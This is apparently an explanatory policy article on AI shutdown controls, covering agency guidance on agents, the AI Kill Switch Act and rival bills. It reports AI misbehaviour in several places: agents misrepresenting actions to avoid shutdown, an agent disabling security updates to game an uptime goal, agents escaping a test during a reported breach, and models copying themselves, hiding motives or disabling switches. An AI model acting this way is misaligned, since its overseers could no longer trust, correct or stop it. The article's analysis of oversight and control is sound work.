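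The guidance also covers who may switch off the AI. Operators should negotiate contracts that let them disable a product's AI features under specified conditions, and should ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. Otherwise a plant might depend on its supplier both to stop the AI and to keep the equipment working. The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so each operator has to derive them from its own process.

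### Agents that stop and ask

The May 2026 guidance comes from six of the same agencies and covers AI agents in ordinary IT systems. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature. They put more weight on containment here because they worry more about what an agent can access than about losing an essential service, which is their main concern in a plant.

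The agencies recommend, among other defaults, that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. This works only if the agent recognises its uncertainty and follows the instruction to stop, so it is not a hard shutdown. The agencies give reasons to doubt that an agent will do either. Developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, not to recognise gaps in their knowledge, and an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown.

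Several other recommendations don't rely on the agent's cooperation. Monitoring can trigger an alert or a pause, software can automatically restrict permissions after unexpected behaviour, and a person can interrupt a running task. ASD's ACSC also recommends using several independent monitors and keeping logs that the agent can't alter.

The same list recommends graceful degradation, in which an agent keeps partly working when some functions fail. This can be combined with stopping, since the two can apply to different parts of the task. For example, a refund agent could hold a doubtful payment for a clerk and still tell other customers where their parcels are.

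The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. For decisions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents approve them. This is cheaper than human review, but agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

One of their examples shows why it matters which signal a monitor tracks. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. A monitor that tracked only uptime would report excellent performance while the system became easier to attack.

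Australia's public-sector standard includes all three responses. Agencies should monitor for drift and for changes in what an agent is authorised to do, so that fallback and remediation start in time. Workflows should have clear points for human approval, and the standard suggests having a person watch the agent and intervene when needed as one form of oversight. Agencies should also have kill switches to halt an agent and rollback to restore the last known safe state.

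The Digital Transformation Agency discusses the kill switch under decommissioning, the final stage of a system's life, but an agency needs one from the first day the system operates.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Within 90 days of its enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would have to issue rules requiring large AI companies to maintain the ability to:

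- stop a model from producing outputs,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and
- shut the system down.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials would send an order and the company would carry it out, so the government would have no switch of its own. The bill covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Officials would have to update these definitions every year.

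The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Supporters present this graduated response as a central feature, but the bill only requires officials to consider mandating it. Like the EU AI Act, the bill makes the stop mandatory but does not require a backup.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

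- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended behaviour causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions.

Only the second kind requires harm, so officials could act before a disaster. But the last definition is so broad that a minor deviation might qualify.

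An emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. In the comparison of expected losses, this test covers the harm *H* but not *S*, the harm that stopping the process could itself cause. Officials must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the general rules, but the bill doesn't repeat this duty for emergency orders. A careful official would consider both *H* and *S* anyway, and the bill could easily require it.

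| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after it becomes aware of it |
| The company shuts the system down after an order | No fixed deadline |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in effect |
| The Secretary decides | 5 days, after which silence counts as a refusal |
| The company goes to a federal appeals court | 60 days after the order |

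The reporting deadline is too slow to support an emergency stop. OpenAI discovered its probable role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026. Under a 15-day rule, it could have waited until 4 August to report this, 24 days after the attack began. A mistaken shutdown could also last a week before the Secretary had to rule on it, and the bill sets no test for when a stopped system may restart.

A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI, but about a seventh of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion, so the fine would deter the largest companies less. The government could also go to court.

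The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason for it, but it is unclear whether the bill would apply to that attack. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. Under the bill, red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses, must take place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that the test was still running.

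The text also does not explicitly require companies to test the shutdown, so officials would need to require drills in their rules. A company that falls out of compliance because of a technical defect has 30 days after discovering the defect to correct it without committing a violation.

### Other proposals in Congress

None of the US bills had become law by late September 2026. Their supporters disagree about when the government should step in and how much it should require.

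Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro. Eight days earlier, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. The Senate proposal, like Lieu and Moran's, would make it easier to shut AI systems down.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to early anomaly checking. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would direct NIST to publish standards and best practices for AI agents. These would cover how to find agents on a network, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary. Reports differ on when the bill was introduced, with dates ranging from 3 to 15 September.

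The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could act before an incident happened and before a system was released. But officials would have to judge dangers that might never materialise, so they would probably order more needless stops.

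All these bills looked unlikely to pass. WLRN reported that the House would be away from mid-September until after the midterm elections, that its Speaker did not want to rush AI legislation, and that President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who thought that only a different bill, which Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were then preparing, had a chance before 2027.

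### The case for a mandatory switch

The simplest argument for requiring a kill switch is that no federal law guarantees that an AI company can stop its own system. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), supporters argue that Congress should address this before a crisis. The requirement would add little burden if companies already have such controls, and would matter most for any that don't.

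Lieu's office also argues that the government needs a clear procedure. It says the Department of Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. If officials will intervene anyway, a law with defined triggers, a report to Congress and a right of appeal gives companies more protection than an improvised order.

Some supporters expect a commercial benefit. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper told ITPro that customers could rely on controls they can verify instead of on vendors' claims. Verification would require test evidence, which the bill doesn't explicitly demand.

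The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That suggests the idea is popular, but it is weak evidence of whether voters would accept the interruptions a real shutdown might cause.

Many organisations that use agents are also unprepared to stop them. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The AI Kill Switch Act would not fix this because it applies to the companies that supply the largest models, not to most of their customers.

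### Disruption, authority and misuse

A mandatory shutdown could interrupt services that depend on a model, which is the most practical objection to requiring one. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. Guccione thinks smaller companies are especially exposed because they are more likely to rely on the same few models and have less money for alternatives.

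This is a good reason to require backups and milder measures, but not to drop the shutdown requirement. A company that can slow its model, disable one capability or move hospitals to an earlier version is less likely to need a full shutdown. The bill would be stronger if it required those abilities too. But an earlier version may have the same fault, and customers would have to test their work with it in advance.

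Some critics doubt that a switch is feasible. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares the task to shutting down the whole internet. This is a strong objection to a universal switch, but under the bill, each company has to control only its own systems. A company can stop a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded, so the switch offers little protection once a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public.

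Another difficulty is that the bill lets one cabinet secretary decide that an incident has occurred, after consulting two other officials. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns in ITPro of economic harm if the government uses the switch too aggressively or without clear standards. The broad definition of an unintended goal makes such use more likely. An order can also target a single account that the Secretary considers a risk, so a government could misuse the power against a particular customer.

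The bill limits such misuse by requiring a determination that an incident has occurred, a report to Congress and access to a court. But an order remains in effect during the first appeal. That is reasonable when a delay could be catastrophic, but much harder to justify when the order suspends one customer's account. Congress could set a higher standard of proof for broad or long-lasting orders and have them expire unless a court renews them. It could also require more than one person at the company to authorise a full shutdown, since an attacker who gained control of the switch could cut off millions of users.

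The opposite worry is that the switch won't work when the government needs it. The German broadcaster DW points out that the law would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that capable models may resist shutdown by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have already caught models trying all three.

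The bill treats such resistance as a reason for an emergency order, but by then the ordinary stop may already have failed, in which case ordering the company to use it again would achieve nothing. The rules would need to require a second method that the model can't interfere with, such as cutting the network connection or the power to its servers. Even that would be too late if the model had already copied itself to someone else's computers, so the monitoring has to detect an escape while the company can still contain it.
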